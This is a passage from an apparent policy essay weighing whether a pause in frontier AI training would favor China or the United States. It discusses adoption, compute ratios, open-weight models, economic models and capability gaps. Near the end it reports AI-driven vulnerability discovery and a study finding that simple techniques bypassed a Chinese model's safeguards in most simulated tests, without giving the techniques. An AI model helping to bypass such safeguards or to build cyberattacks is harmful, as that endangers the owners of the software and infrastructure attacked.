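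A pause would make this strategy safer. A cheap model can always lose customers to a new frontier model that does something valuable enough to justify its higher price. During a pause that risk would mostly disappear, and a Chinese manufacturer that built its processes around a model that met its needs could expect the model to keep meeting them.

Chinese planners see their best chance in applying AI to the physical world. Chan lists electric vehicles, smartphones, batteries and sensors as industries that share suppliers with robotics. Local governments have helped set up laboratories where human operators guide robots through tasks to generate training data. Chan judges that American companies lead in self-driving cars and in the models that control robots, but may struggle to manufacture robots on China's scale. China also already has far more factory robots at work than the United States.

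Yang Chao, a researcher at a State Council think tank, argued that the main obstacles to wide use of AI in manufacturing are factories' strict requirements for data and reliability, differences between plants, and projects that cost too much, rather than the limits of large models (China Daily, *Use of AI to expand across industries*, 2026). If he is right, a pause in frontier training would deprive Chinese factories of little that they currently need.

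Yang's remark also shows how much work remains, and American factories presumably face similar obstacles. A pause would help China only if China removed them faster than the United States did. Sheehan doubts that the old campaign methods will achieve this. In the internet campaign of the 2010s, a restaurant or nail salon could join a platform like WeChat and start taking orders and payments almost at once. Putting AI into a factory's production means connecting machines, cleaning up records and changing how people work, which requires either skilled in-house staff or specialized startups. Beijing can most easily direct state-owned enterprises, which are not known for their technical talent.

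Sheehan also gives the best reasons for optimism about adoption in China. Engineers in Guangdong can work close to the factories where they test their machines. Richer cities can still pay for early experiments, and businesses elsewhere may copy the ones that make money. Unlike Ding, he thinks China has been very good at spreading technology over the past 20 years. CSIS thinks it is unclear whether China has a diffusion advantage at all, since surveys of AI use contradict one another and American firms are well ahead in cloud computing.

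Alexander's point about a command economy also needs some qualification. Taxi drivers in Wuhan protested against Baidu's robotaxis, and Sheehan noticed that the State Council's AI Plus text includes a sentence on reducing AI's effect on employment. JPMorganChase reports two Chinese rulings that employers can't lay off workers because of AI. A firm has less reason to buy a machine if it must keep the workers the machine replaces. The Chinese government can override such concerns, but it may not want to while youth unemployment is high. The rate was almost 17 percent in March 2026.

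### Price wars and the cost of integration

Low prices help a factory owner who wants to use AI, but they hurt the companies that would supply it. David Lin's *Forged in a Knife Fight* (2026) describes the Chinese market as a contest that destroys everyone's profits. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, cut the price of its Doubao model by 99 percent in May 2024, and its main rivals followed within days. Two years later, DeepSeek made permanent a 75 percent price cut on its newest model. More than 30 provincial-level governments back rival companies, sometimes from other provinces, because each wants credit for the next DeepSeek.

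China became a dominant producer of electric vehicles, for example, yet CSIS reports that the industry's total profits fell by 33 percent between 2017 and 2024. Investors also can't tell how long subsidies will last, since about a third of subsidized industries receive them for only one year. A country can gain a great deal from cheap cars even if the manufacturers earn little. AI is different because a model is of little use to a factory until someone adapts it, and the people who do that work need to earn a living from it.

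Money for such work was short when AI Plus began. Sheehan found that private investment in Chinese AI companies had fallen from about $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024, while investment elsewhere rose steeply. Local governments had also lost much of their income from land sales, and Chinese government revenue had dropped from about 25 percent of GDP in 2015 to a projected 19 percent in 2025. Beijing has since added resources, including a $138 billion national venture capital fund. Chan lists AI in robots and other machines as a key target of the fund, but it is uncertain how much of the money will reach firms that install AI in ordinary factories.

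A training pause could ease the shortage. Chinese laboratories spend heavily to keep up with the frontier, and during a pause they could shift some of that money, and some staff, to customer work. American laboratories could do the same, and they have far more money to shift.

Sheehan leaned toward pessimism. He expected a policy like AI Plus to have most of its effect in roughly its first two years, which for AI Plus would end around August 2027. He thought China might still spread AI faster than the United States over five to ten years, but he would credit that to an economic recovery, easier technology and the persistence of Chinese entrepreneurs. If a pause began in 2028, AI Plus would probably already be past its strongest period.

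### Chinese models in other countries

The case for China also rests on adoption abroad, because most Chinese laboratories have released at least some open-weight models, which foreigners can use without paying the developer. Chan told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese models had overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, where developers share models. Developers had also built more new models from Chinese models than from American ones. JPMorganChase had put the two countries about level for 2025.

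In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Elliot Leavy (2026) cites a BBC report that Alibaba's Qwen models were downloaded three billion times in six months. That is more than one download for every three people on earth, so software must have made most of them automatically. A company that starts a hundred copies of a program may download the same model a hundred times. A download also counts the same whether someone tries the model once and deletes it or a hospital relies on it.

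Figures on use are more informative, and those from OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers send work to many models, also favor China. Xiaomi released its first models in 2025, and within a year they handled nearly a fifth of all tokens there, according to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul 2026). The food-delivery company Meituan entered the market in June 2026, and its model was in the top three by the end of the month. But developers who use such a marketplace can switch models easily and are probably sensitive to price. Large companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic don't appear in the figures.

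Beijing supports the spread of Chinese models with infrastructure and diplomacy. Through the Digital Silk Road, the technology branch of China's overseas investment program, Chinese companies have built networks and cloud services in Southeast Asia, Africa and Latin America. JPMorganChase expects models that arrive this way to influence technical standards and data rules in the countries that adopt them. The State Council's AI Plus document promises to help countries of the Global South build their own AI. China is also setting up a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which 38 countries have joined as founding members, according to China Daily.

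In response, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department in July 2025 to create an American AI Exports Program, in which groups of companies offer foreign buyers complete packages, from chips to applications, with help from federal financing. These packages suit a government that wants a national data center, but they compete less directly with a free model that a startup in Nairobi can run on hardware it already rents. Chan sees the lack of strong American open-weight models as a serious gap, despite offerings from Google, OpenAI and Nvidia, and suggests financial incentives for laboratories to release more.

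During a pause, open-weight models would become outdated more slowly. At present, a free model soon falls behind the newest paid one. If the frontier stood still, a ministry in Indonesia could build on a Chinese model without worrying that it would be obsolete within a year, and no American company could win the ministry back with a breakthrough. American laboratories' one quick response would be to publish the weights of models they had already trained, which a training pause would not prevent. This would reduce their revenue, and it might also reduce safety, because nobody can withdraw a model once people have downloaded it.

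It is also unclear how much power China gains when foreigners use its models. Airbnb relies on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service and keeps the savings. CSIS observes that American success in diffusion depends partly on Chinese models, which complicates any comparison between the two countries. Alibaba may earn nothing from a downloaded model, and it can't switch the model off. China can hope to gain customers for its cloud services and hardware, and influence over standards.

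Even the supply of free models is not guaranteed. JPMorganChase reports that some Chinese firms have begun to keep their best models closed because openness earns them too little. It adds that users may hesitate to depend on software with uncertain origins and weak security guarantees. In that case, controlled American models could spread more slowly but stay in use longer. Overall, it judges that the United States still leads but that China is gaining in the areas where a lead is hardest to reverse.

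### Why Beijing rejected a slowdown

China's government rejected the American calls for a slowdown in 2026, though one might expect it to welcome a pause that would favor China.

The simplest explanation is that nobody had offered China a mutual pause. Amodei's proposal kept the export controls on chips, so China would slow its research and still lack the hardware to run models as widely as America can. A government could refuse those terms but accept a pause on equal terms.

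Chinese leaders may also want better models more than Alexander supposes. In the AI Plus document, the State Council asks for stronger base models, new model designs, advances in AI chips and "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. MIIT's plan for factories includes support for high-end training chips. Officials who want all this would see a pause as a loss, even if America lost more. Sheehan notes that some analysts suspect the public emphasis on applications hides a serious effort to build artificial general intelligence. He can't rule this out, but thinks applications are probably still the Communist Party's priority.

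Alexander believes that Chinese leaders mostly discount superintelligence, since they seem so relaxed about being a year or two behind. If he is right, Beijing's refusal is slightly surprising. A government that expected no great benefit from better models would lose little by giving them up, and could ask for something in return, such as access to chips. But if it also saw no great danger in them, it would have no safety reason to stop, and might well suspect that the proposal was a trick.

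Many Americans are just as sure that slowing down would help China. Leavy argues that a country can win the AI race either by owning the open models that everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first, and that Amodei's plan would hurt America's chances of both. His argument concerns inspections and release tests for American companies while China remained free to continue. Chinese commentators object to a slowdown that would preserve the American lead. Each side is objecting to an agreement that would restrict it more than its rival, but the argument from Alexander's three layers applies only to a pause that holds both countries to the same limit.

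## The case that a turn to adoption would favor the United States

American companies own several times as many advanced chips as Chinese companies do, and a pause on equal terms would still leave a large difference. The supply of chips limits how much AI each country can run at once. If deployment depends mainly on chips, a turn to adoption would favor the United States, even though China has more factories that could use the models.

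Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, argues that compute still determines how widely a country can run its models, even though Chinese laboratories have built efficient models and the compute needed to train a model of a given ability halves about every eight months. Compute is also harder to take than knowledge, because ideas leak between laboratories and a thief can copy a model's parameters over the internet, but chips are physical objects. If Chinese laboratories matched the best American model during a pause, by their own work or by theft, the American lead in chips would remain.

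### Nine times as many AI workers

Parrack's analysis for Forethought develops this argument furthest. He thinks the United States can pace its research because its lead of several years in compute matters more than its lead of a few months in research. He estimates that the United States has about nine times as much compute as China, so with equally good models it could run about nine times as many AI workers in its economy and, if necessary, its armed forces. He says this would be enough to set several AI defenders against every Chinese AI attacker and still outnumber China everywhere else.

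In his account, extra compute helps research less than it helps deployment. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, but he expects this to make its research only about 1.9 times faster, roughly the square root of 3.5, because many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Customer service calls mostly don't depend on one another, so nine times the chips can handle about nine times the calls, as long as there are enough calls to answer.

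In *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, more compute adds "digital workers" for tasks that AI can already perform and increases the share of tasks that AI can perform. More compute would still add digital workers during a training pause, but the pause would stop most of the growth in the share of tasks they could do.

The ninefold figure also leaves out human workers, of whom China has far more. As a rough illustration, suppose China has four human workers for every American one, and every worker, human or AI, does the same amount of work. With nine times as many AI workers as China, the United States would overtake it in total labor only once American AI did about 3.4 times the work of all employed Americans. Well before that point, the United States would gain much more per person than China, but China would still have the larger combined workforce.

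Parrack calls nine to one "something of a floor" and arrives at a ratio of roughly 17 to 1 for the compute left for deployment. Suppose China has 1 unit of compute and the United States has 9. If China uses half of its unit for research, it has 0.5 left for deployment. If the United States uses the same amount for research, it has 8.5 left, 17 times as much as China.

This works if American laboratories together use as much compute for research as Chinese laboratories together. If three American laboratories each matched China's entire research effort, they would use 1.5 units, leaving 7.5 for deployment and a ratio of 15 to 1. Either ratio requires the United States to hold its research far below what its compute allows, which describes pacing. In a full pause, neither country would use any compute for frontier research, and the ratio would return to 9 to 1. The ratio falls below 9 to 1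 whenever the United States uses a larger share of its compute for research than China does.

### Moving research compute to inference

JPMorganChase describes the American strategy as a bet that frontier capability brings an unassailable strategic advantage. A pause would suspend that bet, but American companies would keep the chips they had bought for it. Some proposals would direct those chips to serving customers. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) suggests that the government could enforce a temporary pause by requiring companies to spend all their compute on inference. A looser version would reserve 70 percent of compute for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research that companies must publish.

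The effect on the balance depends on how each country divides its compute beforehand. The deployment ratio equals 9 times the share of American compute used for inference, divided by the share of Chinese compute used for inference. The shares below are invented to illustrate the formula, with China's total compute again set at 1.

| Invented research shares | US inference before | Chinese inference before | Ratio before | Ratio in a full pause |
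|---|---|---|---|---|
| US 60%, China 40% | 3.6 | 0.6 | 6 | 9 |
| US 50%, China 50% | 4.5 | 0.5 | 9 | 9 |
| US 40%, China 60% | 5.4 | 0.4 | 13.5 | 9 |

A pause could raise or lower the American lead in deployment, depending on which country had committed a larger share of its chips to research. Even if that country were China, the United States would run far more AI than before, though China would gain proportionally more.

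There is a theoretical reason to expect similar shares in both countries. *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the resources behind AI, notes that a developer can train a model longer so that it needs less compute per answer. Suppose ten times more training compute cuts inference compute by nine-tenths. Then 10 units of each give the same performance as 1 unit of training and 100 of inference, for a total of 20 units instead of 101. The split that uses the least compute is therefore about half training and half inference. But this calculation leaves out the many experiments laboratories run that never become products.

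Published figures for actual companies are scarce. *Compute costs more than talent in AI* (2026), a blog post that draws on Epoch AI's estimates, reports that the Chinese company Z.ai spends 58 percent of its money on compute for developing and training models. The other 42 percent covers salaries as well as any other compute, so research must take at least 58 percent of the company's compute. Anthropic spent an estimated $6.8 billion on compute in 2025, but that figure combines training and inference. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

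Z.ai probably isn't typical of China. It was the most research-heavy of the three companies in the comparison, and giants such as Alibaba and ByteDance have many more users to serve. If it were typical, China would resemble the last row of the table, and a pause would narrow the American lead in deployment. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes Epoch AI's count of compute at the five largest American developers, which combines research and inference. Nobody has published comparable national shares of compute used for each, so we don't know whether a pause would widen or narrow the American lead.

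The amount of compute released would also depend on what the rule counted as training. Epoch AI found that final training runs use a small share of research compute at OpenAI and the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax, while experiments and other development work use most of it. A ban on final runs alone would therefore free few chips, though the companies would have less reason to continue the experiments.

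Much of the world's AI compute is outside the frontier laboratories. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (2026) estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI used 20 to 30 percent of the world total at the end of 2025, with perhaps 5 percent more in other companies' data centers that serve their models. Google's and Meta's laboratories used roughly another 15 percent. The rest ran cloud services, recommendation systems and other work that a pause would barely affect. If American laboratories used half of American compute and devoted 60 percent of that to research, a pause would shift only 30 percent of the national total.

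Inspectors would have to check that the chips had moved from training to inference. One approach is to limit the data flowing in and out of servers, since inference on text needs very little. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* calculates that Google's text traffic is about 20 kilobytes per second for each rack of servers. A limit of 100 kilobytes per second would not affect most of that work, whereas training across many racks requires them to exchange far more data. The limit would suit chatbots better than the video-processing AI that many factories want.

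### Other estimates of the ratio

Most recent estimates fall somewhat below Parrack's. Wang (2026), in *America and China*, an essay for the Hoover Institution, estimates that the United States has roughly seven times China's compute capacity. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, in *Why America Wins*, estimated that the United States had 75 percent of advanced chips in 2024 and China had 15 percent, a ratio of 5 to 1, and expected little change through 2027. In late 2025, Scott Alexander put the US advantage at about 10 to 1.

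A count of chips gives a similar answer. Analysts convert different chips into "H100-equivalents", after a widely used Nvidia model. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute, which implies a total of about 2 million. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) estimates that the main American cloud companies hold about 16 million, a ratio of 8 to 1. The ratio would be about 10 to 1 at the low end of Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips (290,000) and 5.5 to 1 at the high end (1.6 million).

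| Estimate | US to China | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Parrack, October 2026 | about 9 to 1 | National AI compute |
| Wang, November 2026 | about 7 to 1 | Compute capacity |
| AI Futures Project, for 2024 | 5 to 1 | Advanced chips suitable for AI |
| Calculation from the chip counts above | 5.5 to 1, up to 10 to 1 | Chips of American cloud companies and chips in China |

These figures mostly describe who has the chips, but deployment depends on who uses them. Chinese companies also rent American chips through the cloud, and estimates of how many range from 670,000 H100-equivalents to about 9 million. Counting the rented chips as China's would reduce the American lead from 8 to 1 to a little under 6 to 1 at the low end. At the high end, China would be using more compute than the United States. The high figure is an upper bound rather than a likely value, but the estimate's author mainly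 concluded that nobody knows the true number. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* proposes that cloud companies identify their customers so that the American government can find out.

Rented chips are a less secure basis for adoption than owned ones because Washington can restrict the rental, as it began to do in November 2026. But American cloud infrastructure also helps Chinese models spread, as Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*. An American data center that runs Alibaba's Qwen for a customer in Brazil adds to both American revenue and Chinese influence.

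China might try to make up for having less computing power by pooling it. In 2022 it launched a National Unified Computing Power Network, which CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* compares to an electrical grid, with a target of more than 300 exaflops (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second) by 2025. Pooling matters more for training, where one project needs enormous numbers of chips working together, than for inference, where separate hospitals, for example, can run their models in different places. A pause would therefore reduce one of the benefits of central control, though a national network could still send work to idle chips.

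### RAND's model of a compounding lead

A lead in deployment might also grow over time. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, Sytsma (2026) asks when an early lead in AI fades, as most technological leads have, and when it compounds until the rival can't catch up. He calls the second outcome a decisive economic advantage.

His model has two economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them. In simplified form, after any initial head start has ended, the gaps change as follows:

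- The technology gap grows by β times the deployment gap, because a country that uses AI widely learns how to improve it. It shrinks at a rate p as the follower copies.
- The deployment gap grows by ρ times the technology gap, because better AI is useful in more places, and shrinks at a rate q. If it exceeds the hardware gap, a shortage of chips holds it back.
- The hardware gap grows by μ times the income gap, because a richer country can buy more chips, and shrinks at a rate r.

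Income depends on both technology and deployment, which completes a feedback loop. If hardware is plentiful, the lead compounds when β × ρ is greater than p × q, meaning that learning and deployment strengthen each other faster than copying and saturation weaken them. Sytsma calls this a development flywheel. In one of his examples, β and ρ are 0.9 while p and q are 0.2, so the products are 0.81 and 0.04. When chips are scarce, the lead compounds through reinvestment if β × μ is greater than p × (r − μ). The leader earns more, buys more chips, deploys more AI, learns from it and earns more again.

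Sytsma also allows for an intelligence explosion, in which better AI speeds up the development of still better AI. The technology gap then grows by itself instead of shrinking.

The model makes the strong assumptions that AI can do any job a human can, that it works reliably, and that nobody loses control of it. It leaves out allies and third countries, and its result is a difference in income, not military power. Sytsma also derived a version in which AI replaces human labor only imperfectly, and found that a decisive advantage was still possible.

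He ran 4,000 simulations, each covering 20 years, with widely varying parameters. The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's in 39 to 62 percent of runs, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment. The gap closed in only 20 to 24 percent. In the remaining runs, it was still widening slowly after 20 years, and the leader's income was on average only about 30 percent higher.

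Those proportions partly reflect the parameters Sytsma chose. He drew the self-feedback of technology evenly from a range between −0.3 and 0.5. Five-eighths of that range is positive, so about that share of the runs should have included an intelligence explosion from the start. Of the 2,024 runs that reached the hundredfold gap, 96 percent included one. Only 82 of the roughly 1,500 runs without one reached the gap, 80 of them through reinvestment in hardware. In a shorter summary of the work, Sytsma gives a median of 14.5 years for this route, compared with about 10 for an intelligence explosion.

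The model therefore gives only modest support to the American case during a pause. A halt to frontier training should prevent an intelligence explosion, so the only relevant runs are the roughly one in eighteen that reached the extreme gap through accumulation. A pause would also lower β, since a company could learn from its customers but couldn't use what it learned to train a more capable model. If β fell to zero, neither condition for a compounding lead could hold within Sytsma's ranges, and the American lead would gradually shrink. But β would stay above zero, because his measure of technology also includes better software and working methods.

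Reinvestment might weaken too. The investment firm Activant Capital finds that free models handle the most tokens on OpenRouter, but that revenue is concentrating sharply in closed models because customers still pay extra for the best performance. American laboratories earn most of that premium. During a pause, open-weight models could catch up and erode the premium, leaving those laboratories with less income to spend on new chips.

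In the model, either country could be the leader. Sytsma writes that China's record of large-scale deployment and construction gives it ways to gain an advantage without relying on frontier models. The United States is favored because it already has more hardware and can restrict its rival's supply. His simulations suggest that a follower can usually keep an accumulated lead from becoming extreme by targeting the leader's chips and investment. China has fewer ways to do this, though Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, note that some of the chokepoints in critical minerals lie outside the democratic world.

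### Idle chips and cheaper models

Having nine times as much compute as China would be much less useful to the United States if American organizations didn't have enough work for it. Suppose, hypothetically, that China had useful work for its 1 unit of compute, but American organizations had useful work for only 3 of their 9. The effective US advantage would be 3 to 1, and the other 6 units would sit idle or do work of little value.

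In the spring of 2026, Epoch AI researchers found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026). A related article, *Is a compute crunch coming?*, predicts that frontier access will become more expensive and that everyday users will move to smaller models. In a shortage like this, extra chips are valuable, and a country without enough of them has to turn customers away.

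A pause could end the shortage. A laboratory that had used 60 percent of its compute for research could serve 2.5 times as much work if it moved that compute to inference. The demand figures also come from a period when each new model brought new uses, so demand might grow more slowly once models stopped improving. Companies could still use spare compute to run models for longer on each task or have them check one another's work, but each extra hour of checking would probably be worth less than the last. How much of the extra compute organizations could use would depend largely on how fast they reorganized their work.

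More efficient models would make the American lead in chips matter less. If a new method halves the chips that a task requires and both countries adopt it, the United States can still complete nine times as much work, but China needs fewer chips to cover its most valuable uses. The lead in completed work shrinks only if the method stays in China, which is hard to arrange when Chinese laboratories publish the weights of many of their models. However, Chinese laboratories put a larger share of their effort into efficiency than American ones, so their products might need less compute for some time. If they needed half as much, a ninefold lead in chips would become a 4.5-fold lead in completed work.

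### Chip sales and Chinese production

The quickest way to narrow the ratio would be for the United States to sell China more chips. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Khan, Burga and colleagues, 2025), written for IFP, examined the consequences of such sales. Shortly after its publication, Semafor reported that the Commerce Department would allow exports of the H200, a more powerful relative of the H100. Smuggling adds to legal sales. The *Fortune* commentary *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) states that $10 billion of restricted Nvidia chips have reached Chinese companies and the Chinese military.

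While factories can't keep up with demand, each chip sold to China is one that an American company can't buy. If the United States had 9 of every 10 chips and one of those 9 went to China instead, the ratio would drop from 9:1 to 4:1. China might well ask for chips as the price of joining a pause. If the United States agreed, it would be trading away the advantage that made the pause look safe.

Domestic production is a slower route. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) found that Chinese chips were closing the gap in computing power and data transfer but still faced major bottlenecks. One bottleneck, according to the AI Futures Project, is that the best chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography, a way of printing very fine circuits, and a single Dutch company makes the machines. The project expected significant Chinese production in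 the early 2030s if export controls stayed weak and in the late 2030s if they became strict. Beijing is trying to speed this up, and Egan reports close to $100 billion in one state chip fund.

A US advantage based on chips would be much less certain in a ten-year pause than in a two-year one. Sytsma cites construction times of 2.5 to 6.5 years for chip factories, so a factory begun on the first day of a two-year pause would contribute nothing before the pause ended. The ratio would depend mostly on sales, smuggling and factories already under way during those two years, but over ten years it could depend on China's own industry.

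### Electricity and building sites

Chips also need power and data centers to house them. Egan warns that permitting rules and a shortage of electricity threaten American data centers, while rivals with fewer rules, more capital and spare energy can build quickly. IFP's 2026 recommendations ask Congress to ensure that companies can build data centers in America. Residents who object to a project's noise, water use or effect on their bills can delay it, and a pause would not make them more willing to accept the project.

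These limits mainly affect growth. The chips already running have electricity, so the ratio wouldn't collapse when a pause began, but it could shrink over time. In a hypothetical case where China doubled its compute every year while local opposition and power shortages held American growth to 50 percent, the ratio would fall from 9 to about 6.8 after one year and about 5 after two. But China would need enough chips to double its compute, and its chip supply is currently tighter than its power supply. In 2025, the AI Futures Project expected the United States to find enough electricity through 2028 but thought China would be in a strong position if the decisive period came in the 2030s.

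American companies can get around some of the shortage. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy recommend that data centers generate clean power on site, such as from solar microgrids, while they wait for a grid connection. Companies can also build abroad. A 2025 agreement with the United Arab Emirates includes plans for a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi and imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Such sites add to the compute that American companies control, but a foreign government controls the land and the power supply. They would help American firms serve customers around the world but might be less useful for sensitive government or military work, which agencies may not want to run abroad.

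## The case that frontier capability would still decide the balance

Some people expect the quality of a country's models to matter more than how much it uses them, even during a pause, contrary to what the cases for China and for the United States both assume. One argument is that models below a certain level of ability can't do some tasks at all, so a country gains nothing on those tasks by using weaker models widely. Another is that AI may soon automate its own improvement, in which case whoever resumed training first could overtake a rival that had spent the pause on adoption. They also argue that better models need less adaptation by their users, so the country with the best models would find adoption easier too.

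The clearest statements of this view come from Anthropic. They describe open competition, so applying them to a pause is an inference.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's May 2026 policy paper *2028* divides the competition into four fronts: intelligence (who develops the most capable models), domestic adoption, global distribution, and resilience (political stability during the economic transition). Anthropic ranks intelligence first. It expects frontier capabilities to cause the largest geopolitical changes and to drive adoption and exports.

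Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security, had given a Senate subcommittee a similar list in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*. He put the frontier first, then diffusion abroad, then adoption at home. He warned that America could sprint ahead on models and still "lose the marathon" if its companies and agencies adopted AI too slowly. He said China's manufacturing and defense industry is more than twice the size of America's, which might put China in a far better position to exploit powerful AI.

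Both statements come from one company, which sells frontier models and campaigns for tighter chip controls and a lasting American lead. Customers who thought a slightly weaker model was good enough would have less reason to pay its prices. The warnings about adoption also serve its interests, because they give people a reason to buy more American AI.

In Anthropic's first scenario for 2028, Washington closes the gaps in its chip controls and stops "distillation attacks", in which Chinese laboratories use fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers and train their own models on them. American models are then 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. In the second scenario, Washington does little and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Beijing makes up the difference through AI Plus by putting its models to better use in its economy and armed forces than the United States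 does, and the balance of power shifts in China's favor.

The second scenario shows that Anthropic's ranking depends on the size of the gap. A lead of a year or two would outweigh faster adoption by the rival, but a lead of a few months might not. A pause that began soon would hold the gap at a few months, so the result would resemble the second scenario more than the first. Someone who accepts Anthropic's reasoning therefore has grounds to oppose a pause, as Amodei does, but little reason to expect America's better models to decide the balance during one.

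### How far apart the models are

Estimates of the current gap range from about three to seven months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used a general index of ability. For each open-weight model, he found when a public closed model (one available only through its developer) first reached the same score. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry made a similar comparison of hacking skills alone for Epoch AI in October.

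Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also test the models. Their July estimates appear in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

| Estimate | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag behind closed American models |
|---|---|---|---|
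| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese) | General | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Ergo, from Amazon (American) | General | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | Best available | General | About 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (Chinese) | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (Chinese) | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (Chinese) | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
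| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 (Chinese) | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The figures differ partly because of when people measure. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and the gap had grown to 93 days by December 3 because no better open-weight model had appeared. Counts made just after a Chinese release make the gap look small. In July, after new models from Moonshot and Alibaba, a newspaper that Alibaba owns reported that the American lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks (Chow, 2026, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*). But Raschka puts Moonshot's model, Kimi K3, 95 days behind when its weights came out, and government testers found it significantly weaker at hacking than the newest frontier models (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*).

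The choice of test matters even more. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 91 percent and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 93 percent. On a private test in which models rewrite software tools in another programming language, the scores were 42 and 80. Once the best models answer nearly everything correctly, a test can't show how far apart they are. For a related reason, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against using one set of tests for all models, since every benchmark is a product of its era. Longer tasks also show a wider gap. AISI found GLM-5.2 four months behind on short hacking tasks but almost seven months behind on simulated attacks against whole networks.

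Gaps in hacking ability also vary because progress has been uneven. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend when it appeared in April 2026. A jump like that widens the measured gap until rivals catch up.

None of these figures exactly measures the gap between the two countries. Amazon's Ergo is open-weight but American, and the best Chinese models are not always open-weight. Raschka also leaves out models that labs keep private.

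At present, a country that is "four months behind" needs roughly four months to match the leader's current models. If a pause kept both countries from advancing, the gap would be a fixed difference in what their models could do.

Mozilla, which favors open models, estimates in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that they lag closed models by 4.4 months. The estimate is based on the length of tasks that models complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. For closed models, this length doubles about every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means the leader can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.7, times as long. If the best closed model could manage 12-hour tasks, the best open one could manage tasks of about seven hours. A pause at that point would leave the leader with a lasting advantage mainly on jobs between those two lengths. How much that advantage mattered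 would depend on which jobs they were.

### Software flaws as a threshold

Finding and exploiting software flaws is the best recent example of a job where a modest lead mattered. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organizations that maintain important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within a month the company and these partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February. The organization and the product were the same, so most of the difference probably came from the model, though Mozilla may also have searched harder.

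Giving a weaker model more time does not always make up for a gap in capability. AISI let models spend up to 100 million tokens on a simulated attack with 32 steps. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long plan, but in either case running more copies might not have helped.

The American lead in this area lasted between four and five months. On August 14, the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and held back the weights for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic, found that this model too could build complete attacks by itself, and that simple techniques bypassed its safeguards in 64 to 100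 percent of simulated tests. GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 on a test of finding flaws, 84.5 percent against 83.8, but still trailed it on a test of exploiting them, 54.4 percent against 78.0, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

Defenders made less use of the months before GLM-5.3 than the count of 10,000 flaws suggests. By May 22, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had patched 75. Many of the reports were recent, and some patches probably went uncounted. But many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. Meanwhile, companies using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker but generally available model, fixed more than 2,100 flaws of all kinds in three weeks, largely because they were repairing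 their own code. The better model determined which flaws anyone could find, but the number fixed depended on having people to write the patches and on who controlled the code.

An attacker doesn't have to wait for maintainers and may need only one unpatched flaw. A lead in capability can therefore translate into power faster in attack than in defense. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built a model like Mythos Preview first, Beijing could have used it to get further into American infrastructure.

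A pause would preserve such a lead only under certain rules. If a pause had begun in June 2026 and banned only models more capable than any that existed, Z.ai could still have trained GLM-5.3, because Mythos Preview already existed. The lead would have ended on about the same date. A rule that held each country at its own level would have preserved the lead, but China would have had little reason to agree to it.

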